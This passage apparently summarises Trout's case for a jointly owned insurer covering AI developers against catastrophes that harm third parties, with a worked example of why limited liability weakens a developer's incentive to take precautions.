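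Suppose a developer with $50 billion to lose has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $2.5 billion of harm a year but save the developer only $0.25 billion, because the developer would go bankrupt before it had paid for all the damage. If an insurer covered the whole $500 billion and priced the risk correctly, the precaution would cut the annual premium from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, and the developer would buy it. If the premium stayed the same with or without the precaution, the developer would have no financial reason to take it.

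Trout finds that insurance is most useful against catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because companies may be unable to pay for such disasters and managers tend to underestimate them. Insurance adds less for small accidents and faulty products, where customers and lawsuits already give companies a reason to be careful. Catastrophes that harm others are also the risks that buyers are least likely to pay to reduce.

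That potential depends on who the insurer is and how much competition it faces. Trout's review includes insurers that charged too little to win business, and some that encouraged customers to complete paperwork or hide information instead of reducing risk. Requiring every AI company to buy modest cover could repeat those failures. The jointly owned insurer that Trout favours would instead give only a few major developers extensive cover for catastrophes. Trout would also bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout thinks this arrangement would work best under a law that made developers liable for harm without victims having to prove fault.

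A jointly owned insurer would create shared fate by contract, because each developer would help pay for the others' accidents. Each would then have a financial reason to show a careless rival how to contain its agents. But the owners might also charge a new competitor high premiums to keep it out of the market, which would raise the antitrust problem again.

Nobody has much data on AI catastrophes, so the insurer could set its prices badly wrong. It would also have to cap its payouts. If the policy covered only $50 billion of a $500 billion accident, the premium would reflect a tenth of the harm, and the developer would still have little financial reason to prevent the rest.
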